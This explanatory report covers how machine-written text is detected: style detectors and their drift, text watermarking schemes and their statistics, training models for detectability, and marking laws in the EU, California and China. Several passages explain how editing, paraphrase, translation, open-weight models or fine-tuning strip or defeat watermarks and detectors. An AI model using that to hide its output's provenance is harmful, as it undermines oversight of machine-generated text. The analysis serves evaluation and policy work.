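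Pangram labelled 98.3% of the fully machine-written reviews as "AI", none of the unedited human reviews and 3.1% of the polished ones. GPTZero's rates were 95.8%, 1% and 3.4%. The NeurIPS conference had over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If reviewers had polished all of them this way, about 2,250 would have been labelled "AI" at a 3% rate. Polished reviews were more likely to receive that label when the editing prompt included the paper or left out the instruction to preserve content, because the model then added material of its own.

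Saha and colleagues warn against applying their 3% rate to whole papers. In 2026, one track of NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions because Pangram had flagged large parts of their text. Polishing alone would very rarely get that much of a paper flagged if errors in different parts were independent, but a writer's style could trigger errors throughout. This test used short reviews, so it can't measure how often that happens.

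Karr and colleagues found much higher rates. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite published abstracts to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively.

The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Saha and colleagues asked for polishing, while Karr and colleagues required changes and did not limit the model to grammar. They describe their rewriting as a stand-in for permitted assistance, but some institutions would not permit that much. Karr and colleagues also counted scores of at least 0.5 as flags, whereas the 3% covers only reviews that the detectors labelled "AI", not "Mixed".

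It is also unclear which of these flags are errors. A model chose some of the words, so a detector of machine wording may be right to flag a text even if the ideas and most of the work are the author's. Since version 3.0, Pangram has tried to measure the amount of editing. Saha and colleagues explain that its developers train it on how far an edited text has moved from the human original. Public datasets often classify edited texts differently. In one that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, yet the edited texts were labeled as machine-written. Desai and colleagues therefore excluded Pangram's results on edited texts from their accuracy figures.

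*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. A school that runs the detector on essays students wrote in another language and then translated with AI has no published error rate to rely on.

### Drift in human writing

With a fixed threshold, a detector's false positive rate (FPR) rises if people start to write more like language models. Suppose scores for human writing follow a bell curve and the threshold gives an FPR of 1%. If the average score rises by half a standard deviation, the FPR rises to 3.4%. The relative increase is larger for stricter thresholds. The same shift raises an FPR of 0.01% to about 0.06%, more than six times as high.

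Karr and colleagues found a pattern that could reflect such a shift. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. In the later period, Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry abstracts. Theologians' usual style can't explain this difference on its own, because neither detector flagged any theology abstracts from the earlier period.

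The people who wrote the later abstracts may have used language models, picked up model phrasing from their reading, or both. Karr and colleagues don't know how the abstracts were written, so they call the figures flag rates, not false positive rates. Undisclosed model use seems likely to account for a good part of the increase, since Pangram has such a low false positive rate on older text. But that text was written before human writing could have begun to drift towards model phrasing, so the low rate can't rule out drift.

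Human writing also changes for other reasons, and this drift raised the false positive rate of a classifier that Ren and colleagues trained on abstracts from 2010. When they used classifiers trained on 2020 data to estimate the increase in machine writing in later abstracts, the result was more than three times as large as the estimate from a method that adapts to recent unlabelled text. Pangram 3.3.2's estimate was close to the lower figure. Nobody knows the true share of machine writing in those abstracts, but the results suggest that ordinary drift can badly mislead a simple classifier, and that a commercial detector with more varied training data has coped better so far.

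People's writing may not keep moving towards that of models. Some people may copy phrases they often read, while others may avoid words that now look machine-written, such as "delve". Preference tuning also keeps changing which phrases models use most, so people may pick up a phrase just as new models stop using it.

Vendors need recent human writing to measure drift and correct for it, but they can no longer assume that a person wrote the text they find online. Ren and colleagues, who discussed the problem with companies in the field, know of no solution except paying people to write under conditions that prevent them from using a model. Such writing is expensive, and it may differ from what the same people write at school or at work.

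## Watermarking as an alternative to detecting style

Vendors have to keep retraining their detectors because each new model can have a new style. Watermarking avoids this problem because its detector checks only for a pattern that the provider added to the text. But the pattern can form only where the model has more than one plausible next token, and preference tuning tends to leave fewer such places.

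### Placing and finding the pattern

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple scheme that later studies often use as a baseline. Before choosing each token, the program combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list. The program then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual. The lists depend on the preceding token, so they usually change from one position to the next.

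When δ is 2, the boost multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by exp(2) ≈ 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the program picks the green one 88% of the time. If the model is almost certain of a token, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the program will nearly always pick it even when it is red.

Detection requires the key but not the language model. The detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and computes

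z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and g is the number that are green. Someone who writes without the key uses green tokens only by chance, so g should be close to γT. The denominator is the standard deviation of g for such text, so z measures how many standard deviations g lies above γT. If the detector flags texts with z above 4, the false positive rate (FPR) is about 3 in 100,000.

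Suppose the two lists are the same size (γ = 0.5) and each token of a watermarked text has a 75% chance of being green. A text of 200 tokens has about 150 green ones, compared with the 100 expected without a watermark, and z is 50/√50 ≈ 7.1. If the chance is only 58%, the text has about 116 green tokens and z is about 2.3. Since z grows with the square root of the length, the average text reaches a z of 4 after 64 tokens at 75% green, but only after 625 tokens at 58%. With 200 tokens and a threshold of 4, the detector would catch practically all of the 75% texts and about 4% of the 58% texts. Lowering the threshold until the FPR is 1% would let it catch just under half of the 58% texts.

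Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested these settings, with δ at 2, on the base model OPT-1.3B, using it to continue news-like web pages. On average, 159.5 of every 200 tokens were green, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. Most of the texts it missed were ones where the model had little choice of words, typically because it was repeating text from its training data.

### Why a new style does not matter

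The calculation doesn't use any information about how models or people write. If a provider releases a model that writes shorter sentences or drops the em dash, the same key and detector still work, and nobody needs to collect examples of the new model's text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) contrasts watermarking with services like Pangram, which look for habits of phrasing such as frequent use of the word "quietly".

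The FPR doesn't depend on the human writer's style either. The green tokens are chosen at random, so a non-native speaker or a person who has picked up phrases from chatbots should use about the expected number of them. Repetition is an exception, because "Obama" after "Barack" always gets the same colour, and a person who uses the name twenty times could produce many green tokens by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

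### Google's tournament method

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. SynthID-Text selects each token through a small tournament instead of boosting a list of tokens.

The program combines the key with the preceding four tokens and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a random score of 0 or 1 for each round. In a version with three rounds, it draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It pairs them up and keeps the candidate with the higher score in each pair, breaking ties at random. It does the same with the four winners using the second round's scores, then with the last two using the third's, and the remaining candidate becomes the next token. The experiments generally used 30 rounds. To test a text,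 the detector recomputes the scores of its tokens and averages them. Ordinary text should average about 0.5, and watermarked text more.

With two candidates in each match, the method leaves every token's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, because both candidates come from the model's own distribution and each is equally likely to get the higher score. A green-list boost can change these average probabilities. For example, if a model gives one word a probability of 94% and a single alternative 6%, a boost of δ = 2 with lists of equal size lowers the likelier word's average probability to 89%.

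Google tested the method on live traffic in Gemini, its chatbot. It sent some queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without a watermark, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark does make repeated answers to the same prompt somewhat less varied, which people can't notice when they rate a single answer.

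### How tuning weakens a watermark

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is the usual measure of how much choice a model has, where the sum runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has probability 1 and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

Suppose that at every position a base model gives one token a probability of 50% and two others 25% each, an entropy of 1.5 bits. After tuning, one token has 94% and another has 6%, an entropy of 0.33 bits. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, about 76% of tokens are green before tuning and 58% after, averaged over the tokens' possible colours. These percentages are close to those in the two cases worked out above, so the detector would need roughly ten times as much text from the tuned model.

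Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind. With the same γ and δ, the expected share of green tokens is at least 0.88 × S, where S is the average over positions of Σ p/(1 + 0.76p), a variant of entropy. If the model is certain of every token, S is 0.57 and the bound is 50%, which is the share expected in text without a watermark. For OPT-1.3B, S averaged 0.807, so the expected number of green tokens in 200 is at least 142. They observed an average of 159.5.

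The tournament method has the same weakness. If both candidates in a match are the same token, they have the same score, which averages 0.5. If they differ, the winner has the higher of two random scores, which averages 0.75. Two draws differ with probability 1 − Σp², so the average after one round is 0.5 + (1 − Σp²)/4. In the example, this is 0.66 before tuning and 0.53 after.

### Watermark strength on tuned models

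Dathathri and colleagues name RLHF as a possible cause of lower entropy, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* measured such a drop in OLMo 2 after both instruction tuning and DPO. Neither result shows how many watermarked texts a detector would miss because of lower entropy.

Bahri and Wieting (2025) measured detection on tuned models in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*. They had Gemma 7B Instruct generate answers to general requests using various watermarks, and compared the first 100 tokens of each answer with human answers to the same requests. One of the watermarks is by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and like SynthID-Text it aims to leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average. They also trained a RoBERTa classifier on the model's unwatermarked text and combined its score with the watermark detector's.

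| Watermark | Accuracy of watermark detector | Accuracy of RoBERTa | Accuracy of both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 0.5 | 58% | 86% | 96% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 81% | 85% | 97% |
| Green list, δ = 3 | 90% | 82% | 98% |
| Aaronson's method | 90% | 86% | 98% |

The watermark detector's accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on the 20% of prompts that left the model the least choice than on the 20% that left it the most. A question such as "Where is Mount Whitney?" allows few different answers, while a request for a haiku about a hiking trail allows many. RoBERTa did about equally well on both kinds of prompt, which is why combining the two detectors worked so well. But a provider that relied on the combination would have to retrain the classifier for each new model. RoBERTa's accuracy in the table also fell from 86% to 82% as δ rose, which suggests that a strong watermark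 slightly disturbs the style the classifier learned.

The 81% for Gemma, a tuned model, is not directly comparable with the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found for OPT, a base model, because the OPT texts were twice as long and the studies used different prompts, list sizes and thresholds.

Other studies also find large differences between models. *WaterMax* (2024) reports extremely low detection rates on Llama 2 7B Chat for both Aaronson's method and the green-list method with a strong boost, and attributes such differences to how developers train and fine-tune their models. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested models that add a watermark while rewriting an existing text. Only small models could reach high watermark strengths. Most model families performed about equally well, but Gemma 3 was unsuitable.

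None of these studies compares a base model with its own tuned version, so they can't show how much preference tuning reduces watermark detection. In theory, tuning should make detection harder, because it narrows the choice of tokens and a narrower choice weakens a watermark. Researchers could measure the effect by applying the same watermark to the saved copies of OLMo from each training stage, with the same prompts and text lengths.

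### Watermark strength and text quality

A provider can compensate for low entropy with a stronger boost, but this changes the text more. Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct in *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*. They scored long answers by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording a text reproduces in the same order. The model scored 22.9 without a watermark, 22.3 with a boost of δ = 5 and 20.7 with δ = 10.

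The law firm ArentFox Schiff objects in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that watermarks sometimes make a model choose a less precise word. This objection is fair for watermarks that strongly boost green-list words. It applies much less to SynthID-Text as Google uses it, because on average a poor word is no more likely to be chosen than it would be without the watermark.

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, released in October 2026, limits the effect in another way. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, 樊 (2026) interviewed the first author of the technical paper, who gave a simplified example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across keys stays at 50%. Any single key still reduces the model's freedom to choose, and some earlier watermarks left it none, because the key and the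 preceding words fixed the next word. TextGrain measures this loss as entropy and keeps it within a set limit. A tuned model has less entropy to begin with, which leaves less for the watermark to use.

Saito and colleagues also tested how a watermark affects behaviour learned through preference tuning. They used DPO to train Llama 3 towards answers that scored well on three tasks, which raised its scores by up to 3.1 ROUGE-L points and, for essays, by up to 0.8 on a nine-point scale. Most of these gains disappeared when they added a green-list watermark. The essay score fell to 6.76, practically the same as the original model's 6.77.

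This result is hard to explain because the same watermark hardly affected the original model's scores. The watermark would have to damage what the model had just learned without affecting anything else. The result also conflicts with the live test in Gemini, a tuned model whose users noticed no difference, although Google's watermark is of the gentler kind. Until someone repeats the experiment with other models and watermarks, the result is weak evidence that watermarks undo preference tuning.

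### Editing, open models and missing watermarks

Editing weakens a watermark by replacing watermarked tokens and by changing the context from which the detector rebuilds the lists for later tokens. Suppose a text has a z-score of 7.1 and someone replaces a random quarter of its tokens. If each list depends on one preceding token, a position still provides evidence only when its token and the one before it are both unchanged. This is true of 0.75² ≈ 56% of positions, so z falls to about 4. If each list depends on four preceding tokens, only 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of positions still provide evidence, and z falls to about 1.7.

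樊 reports that in OpenAI's own tests, textGrain's detector caught 92% of unedited 400-token texts, 66% after 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% after 25% were replaced. Detection also depends on length and subject. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 95% of 400-token psychology passages and 80% of 200-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the writer has less freedom in choosing words.

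A full paraphrase weakens a watermark even more. When Bahri and Wieting had Gemini 1.5 Pro paraphrase watermarked answers, watermark detection fell almost to chance, while detectors that don't use the watermark were still about 70% to 80% accurate. Translation by a person or another company's model also replaces every word. But Anthropic says a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark, even when a person wrote the original.

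Watermarks also require the provider's cooperation. These methods change how a program draws tokens, not the model's weights, so anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Each provider also has its own key, so a school that wanted to check an essay thoroughly would need access to every provider's detector.

The absence of a watermark does not show who wrote a text. Its presence is better evidence, but it shows only that a provider's model probably chose some of the words, not that the model supplied the ideas. If Claude proofreads an essay that a person drafted, it may change too few words for a watermark to be detected, while heavy editing can leave a clear one. Dathathri and colleagues also warn that attackers may be able to copy a watermark and plant it in other text.

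### Which providers watermark text

By late 2026, three of the largest providers had introduced or begun introducing text watermarks, two of them because of new EU rules on marking machine-written text.

Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude would use a version of the same method. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that support it, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The watermark applies worldwide, including when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On several older models, it may be unreliable if a customer changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Only selected organisations can use the detector, including regulators, fact-checkers, educational organisations and independent researchers.

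OpenAI has been more cautious. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which OpenAI published on 5 October 2026, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo reports that the company planned to watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks, but not to make this the default elsewhere. API developers in any country can turn the watermark on for some models. OpenAI restricts its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because of the risk of errors. An essay that ChatGPT writes for a student in the United States will therefore normally carry no watermark, and a teacher could not check for one.

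The French company Mistral published its own watermark on 2 December 2026. *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, much stricter than OpenAI's 1%. The detection rates are not directly comparable because the companies tested different models and texts. Mistral presented the watermark as a research method, so its products may not use it.

### Training a model to be easier to detect

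A provider could also use preference tuning to reward text that its own detector recognises. Saito and colleagues do this with a method called PUPPET. For each prompt, the model writes five answers. A detector rates how machine-like each answer is, and a second program scores how well it does the task. PUPPET puts the two scores on a common scale and averages them, then uses the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and the answer with the lowest as the rejected one in DPO.

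They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on up to 5,000 prompts for each of three tasks, using OpenAI's RoBERTa detector for GPT-2. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, with the task score in brackets. The score is ROUGE-L for the long answers and news summaries, and a mark out of nine from another language model for the essays. The two watermark columns show results for the original model with a watermark, tested with that watermark's own detector.

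| Task | Original model | After PUPPET | Green-list watermark | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 82.5% (22.9) | 100% (25.8) | 89.8% (23.5) | 17.3% (23.5) |
| News summaries | 58.5% (26.5) | 96.5% (28.0) | 95.0% (26.6) | 69.5% (26.5) |
| Essays | 10.5% (6.77) | 84.5% (7.19) | 99.0% (6.75) | 85.5% (6.76) |

PUPPET greatly improved detection on all three tasks, and task scores rose too. Its advantage was largest after an automatic paraphraser had rewritten the outputs, which lowered the average AUROC by 1.2 points for PUPPET but by up to 49.2 points for the watermarks. Saito and colleagues suggest that the model had learned habits of style and sentence structure that paraphrasing does not easily remove, though they did not test this. Training takes one or two hours on a single graphics processor once the five answers per prompt and their scores are ready.

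The method also worked on Qwen 3 models of three sizes. Before the training, the detector's average AUROC decreased with model size, from 0.89 on the smallest to 0.76 on the largest. Afterwards it was at least 0.94 on all three.

These results show that preference tuning need not make detection harder for a provider that controls both the model and the detector. The signal is also in the model's weights, so it would remain when other people run an open-weight model. But further fine-tuning might remove it, just as training on an author's books removed most of the style that commercial detectors recognise.

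The gains in task quality are less certain. Saito and colleagues trained and tested the model with the same quality measures, so it may partly have learned to score well on them. ROUGE-L, for example, measures overlap with a reference text, and a reader might not find higher-scoring answers any better.

PUPPET also lacks the main advantage of a watermark, a false positive rate that doesn't depend on how people write. Its detector still relies on style, so its false positive rate can change with the kind of text or over time. Jabarian and Imas found that the same RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged 95% of human passages at a threshold of 0.5. Saito and colleagues set stricter thresholds using human texts for each task, but they had only about 200 essays and 200 summaries, too few to measure a very low false positive rate.

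The gains were also mostly specific to the detector used in training. When Saito and colleagues trained the model to be easier for the supervised detector MAGE to detect, MAGE's average AUROC rose by 1.0 point, but when they trained it for OpenAI's detector instead, MAGE's AUROC fell by 0.7. The method therefore suits a provider that wants to trace its own model, but doesn't help a school whose detector comes from another company.

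### Searching a provider's logs

A provider could also keep every text its models produce and search this record for a match with a suspect passage. Dathathri and colleagues mention this approach as an alternative to watermarking. It does not rely on a statistical pattern or assumptions about style, so it could still find exact matches after a new release or after tuning lowered the entropy of a model's output. If the search compared meaning as well as wording, it might also find some paraphrases.

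A match is strong evidence only if the passage is long or unusual enough that a person would be unlikely to write the same thing. Short factual answers are a problem, as they are for watermarks, because people and models often word them identically. The provider would also have to store and search an enormous number of private conversations, and an outsider would need the cooperation of every provider whose model might have written the text. No provider has a record of what people generate with open-weight models on their own computers.

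## What unreliable detection means for rules and oversight

Many rules and decisions depend on whether a machine wrote a text. Examples include a school's ban on chatbot essays, a conference's limit on machine-written papers and a law that requires labels on AI-generated articles. When a detector misses a new model's texts, the effect depends on what people use the detector for.

Some decisions concern a single document. In 2026, the publisher Hachette dropped the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an outside analysis concluded that a model had written most of it (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*). Researchers also run detectors on thousands of texts to estimate how common machine writing is, and AI developers can use them to filter machine text out of training data. Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct their estimate,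 but a school can't use those rates to determine which of its flagged students wrote their own essays.

### Judging a single document

The probability that a flag is right depends on the detector's true positive rate (TPR), its false positive rate (FPR) and the share π of the tested texts that are machine-written:

P(machine | flag) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose language models wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and the detector has an FPR of 1%, so it wrongly flags nine of the 900 human essays. With a TPR of 97%, which David's GPT-3.5 classifier reached on that model's own texts, it also flags 97 machine essays, and 92% of its 106 flags are right. The same classifier has a TPR of 22% on texts by o4-mini. If that model wrote all 100 machine essays, the classifier flags 22 of them and the same nine human ones, so only 71% of its flags are right.

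After the switch, 78 machine-written essays pass instead of three, though no more honest students come under suspicion. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a student wrote the essay, since it lowers the chance that the essay is machine-written only from 10% to 8%.

The table gives the probability that a flag is right under other conditions. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the FPR of 0.04% for version 3.3 of the commercial detector Pangram, from a test on 566,745 texts.

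| Machine-written share | FPR | TPR of 97% | TPR of 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 92% | 71% |
| 1% | 1% | 49% | 18% |
| 10% | 0.04% | 99.6% | 98% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 96% | 85% |

When a detector's false positive rate is very low, most of its flags are right even if it misses most of a new model's texts. So poor transfer alone need not lead to many false accusations. But the rate has to be just as low for the writers being checked, and the low published rates come largely from older human text. Suppose 10% of essays are machine-written and the false positive rate for some group of students is 5%. Only 68% of the flags in that group would be right if the detector caught 97% of machine-written essays, and 33% if it caught 22%.

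Poor transfer also makes enforcement unfair among people who break the rule. In the example, a student who uses GPT-3.5 is more than four times as likely to be caught as one who uses o4-mini. Students who can afford the newest model or know how to disguise its style have an advantage.

Repeated testing adds to the risk for honest writers. At a false positive rate of 1%, a student who submits 20 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if errors are independent. If something about the student's style triggers the detector, they may get several false flags, and a teacher could mistake these for confirmation of cheating.

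Agreement between detectors can mislead. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and all seven wrongly flagged the same 18 as machine-written. If the detectors' errors had been independent, with the same average rate, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most. A second detector's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than its error rates suggest, especially if both were trained on similar text.

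### Measuring how common machine text is

Estimates for a large collection don't require every verdict to be right, but they do require the error rates to be known. The share of texts that a detector flags is

measured share = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Suppose 20% of texts are machine-written and a detector has a false positive rate of 1%. With a true positive rate of 95%, it flags 19.8% of the texts, which is close to the actual share. If the true positive rate falls to 60%, it flags 12.8%. Machine writing would then appear to have fallen by about a third, although people are using models as much as before.

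The TPR can fall this far even if the detector works as well as ever on each individual model. If it catches 95% of an old model's texts and 25% of a new model's, its overall TPR drops to 60% once half of the machine text comes from the new model. The measured share of machine text can even fall while the true share rises. If machine writing grew from 20% to 30% of texts during the switch, the detector would flag 18.7% of texts, down from 19.8%.

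Solving the equation for π gives a correction:

π = (measured share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the later measurement, the correction gives (12.8% − 1%) / (60% − 1%) = 20%, which is the true share. But the correction works only with the current TPR. Using the old value of 95% gives 12.6%, so the share still appears to decline.

To find the current TPR, researchers need text from the models people are using, in roughly the right proportions and with realistic prompts and editing. They rarely know these proportions. If they knew only that the TPR was between 50% and 70%, the corrected share could be from 17% to 24%. They also need recent human text of the same kind to measure the FPR. The FPR matters most when machine writing is rare. If a detector with a TPR of 95% flags 1.5% of texts, the corrected share is about 1.1% at an FPR of 0.5% and zero at an FPR of 1.5%.

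Updating the detector can make the measured share jump even when the true share hasn't changed. In the example, an update that restored the TPR to 95% would raise the measured share from 12.8% to 19.8%. Researchers can avoid the jump by running one version on texts from every year, but its TPR may still differ for models from different years.

### One detector version for three years of books

Chakrabarty and colleagues used a single detector version, Pangram 3.3, in their July 2026 study of the market for self-published fiction. They collected the full texts and daily sales of 14,419 genre-fiction ebooks released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They divided each book into chapters and ran them through Pangram, which splits text into short windows and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of windows with any label other than "Human Written".

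| Share of windows flagged | Share of books | Share of revenue around launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% ("substantial AI text") | 20.0% | 11.3% |

Books with substantial AI text made up almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The sample excludes books that hardly sold, so the 20% is not an estimate for all self-published fiction.

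Using one version of the detector ensures that no update caused the rise. Pangram released that version in May 2026, after the last book in the sample came out, so its developers could have trained it on text from the models behind even the newest books. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite only overall average error rates, a 0.04% false positive rate and a 0.14% miss rate, and not rates for the individual models that authors might have used between 2023 and 2026, so nobody can apply the correction year by year.

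The study's data suggest that a moderate loss of accuracy would not change the main figure much. A book written entirely by a model would pass the 25% cutoff even if Pangram caught only a third of its windows. Books that are only partly machine-written are easier to miss. If Pangram caught half of the machine-written windows in every book, a book that was a quarter machine-written would score only 12.5%. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that 24.9% of books scored above 10% and 21.3% above 20%, so in that case the share of books that were more than a quarter machine-written would lie between those two figures, not far above the reported 20.0%.

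This reasoning assumes that the detector misses some windows in every book. It doesn't cover books the detector misses entirely, such as those written by a model fine-tuned on a novelist's work. That kind of fine-tuning almost completely defeated an earlier version of Pangram on short excerpts. If authors have become better at disguising machine text, the real rise was steeper than the measured one.

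Random false positives can hardly push a human book over the 25% cutoff, but they can easily give it at least one flagged window. If a novel has 300 windows and each has a 0.04% chance of a false flag, about 11% of entirely human novels would have at least one. The true rate for single windows may be quite different, and a detector can also flag a window because the author used a model for editing. Books with some flagged windows, but no more than 25%, are therefore hard to interpret.

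Undetected machine books matter more for the study's economic argument. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that weak-selling AI books lowering the average cannot fully explain the drop, because revenue also fell in seven of eight genres among books with no flagged text. But Pangram may have missed some machine books in that group. Books with substantial AI text earned about half as much as those with none. If undetected machine books earned equally little and came to make up 10% of the unflagged group, the group's average revenue would fall by about 5% even if human authors earned as much as before.

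Such misses could explain a small decline, but a large one would require a great many. The question matters in copyright law. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about training on books, the judge wrote that evidence that machine-written books dilute the market could decide whether such training is fair use. A court relying on such figures would need to know how well the detector performs on each year's models.

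### Filtering training data

A developer who uses a detector to filter a large collection of text is not accusing anyone, so a moderate number of random errors may be acceptable. But a detector's errors are not random. A detector that has learned the style of tuned models removes ordinary chatbot prose but leaves in machine text that lacks that style, including text from base models, models fine-tuned on an author's work, "humanizers" and new releases that the detector cannot yet identify.

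A developer might filter a collection of a million documents, of which 800,000 are by people, 180,000 by familiar tuned models and 20,000 by base models. Suppose the detector has a false positive rate of 1% and the detection rates that Anand and colleagues found for Pangram, 98.5% for tuned models and 9.2% for base models. Filtering would reduce the machine-written share of the collection from 20% to 2.6%, but base models' share of the remaining machine text would rise from 10% to 87%. If the tuned text came from a new model and the detector caught only 34% of it, as Pangram did at first with GPT-5.4's abstracts, the collection would still be almost 15% machine-written after filtering.

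How much this matters depends on the purpose of the filter. If the developer wants to keep chatbot habits out of the next model, base-model text may do little harm because it has few of them. If the developer wants to keep out invented facts, base-model text could do more harm than chatbot text, since it drifts off topic and contains made-up claims. Text from the newest tuned models is a problem for both purposes.

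Filtering can also remove some kinds of human text more than others. On unfamiliar kinds of text, the detector that Shen and colleagues tested misclassified most human texts as machine-written. A developer who used such a detector could delete most of a genre and notice only that the collection had shrunk slightly.

Some machine text has probably already entered training data this way, and Milička and colleagues could not rule it out for recent base models. Detection rates don't measure how much the remaining machine text affects a model. To measure that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on collections filtered with different detectors, then compare the models' style and accuracy.

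### Laws on marking and detection

Governments have begun to require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, which could make oversight depend less on style. The most important rule for text is Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, which also covers images, audio and video. It requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that adds marks without making a means of detection available does not comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

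The obligation took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Both dates have passed, so the obligation now covers older systems too.

The European Commission excludes source code and very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, from the marking requirement. It also exempts grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Text that combines human and machine writing needs a mark if the machine's part goes beyond the exempt kinds of editing.

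A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how providers can comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate, so companies that sign can rely on its measures to show that they comply. Others must show that their own methods are good enough. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

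The code usually requires providers to combine at least two kinds of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a summary by a Portuguese law firm, explains that one kind is enough for free-form text because it can't carry metadata. In practice, this means a watermark.

The code also limits who can look for that watermark. Providers must generally offer a free detection tool, but PLMJ notes that they will restrict the less reliable methods, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. A teacher or an ordinary reader may therefore be unable to check an essay. This is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which say that people who may encounter the content should have access to the means of detection.

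Anyone with access must currently try each company's detector in turn. According to the IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to connect their systems, for example through a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use.

Even full compliance would leave much machine text unmarked. Editing can remove a watermark, and people can run open-weight models without one. The obligation applies to complete AI systems, and Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) notes that companies that release only a model may follow the code voluntarily. Detecting content that has lost its marks is also optional, because the code's drafters consider the methods too immature to meet the law's quality requirements. Schools and publishers therefore still depend on detectors that look for style when text is unmarked.

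California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to mark generated content and offer a free public detection tool. Legislators later moved its start date to 2 August 2026. These duties cover only images, video and audio, so they don't apply to plain text such as essays or news articles.

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, cover text. They require visible labels for many services and hidden labels in file metadata, but only encourage watermarks. Text copied out of a file loses the hidden label. The measures do not require providers to offer a public detection tool, but online platforms must check the metadata of what users post. If a platform finds no label but detects other traces of AI generation, it must mark the content as suspected AI output. A platform that relied on a style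 detector for this would miss text from new models and wrongly label some human writing.

| Law | Marking | Detection tool | Covers text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Required | Required | Yes |
| California AI Transparency Act | Required | Required | No |
| China's labelling measures | Required | No public tool, but platforms must check for labels | Yes |

### Using a detector responsibly

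An institution that relies on a detector should test it on every major new model. This takes little effort, because anyone with access to the model can generate the texts. With 100 texts, a measured TPR of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a drop from 97% to 22%. The prompts should resemble what people would ask for, including requests to imitate a style. The institution also needs to test recent human texts periodically, in case changes in human writing have raised the FPR.

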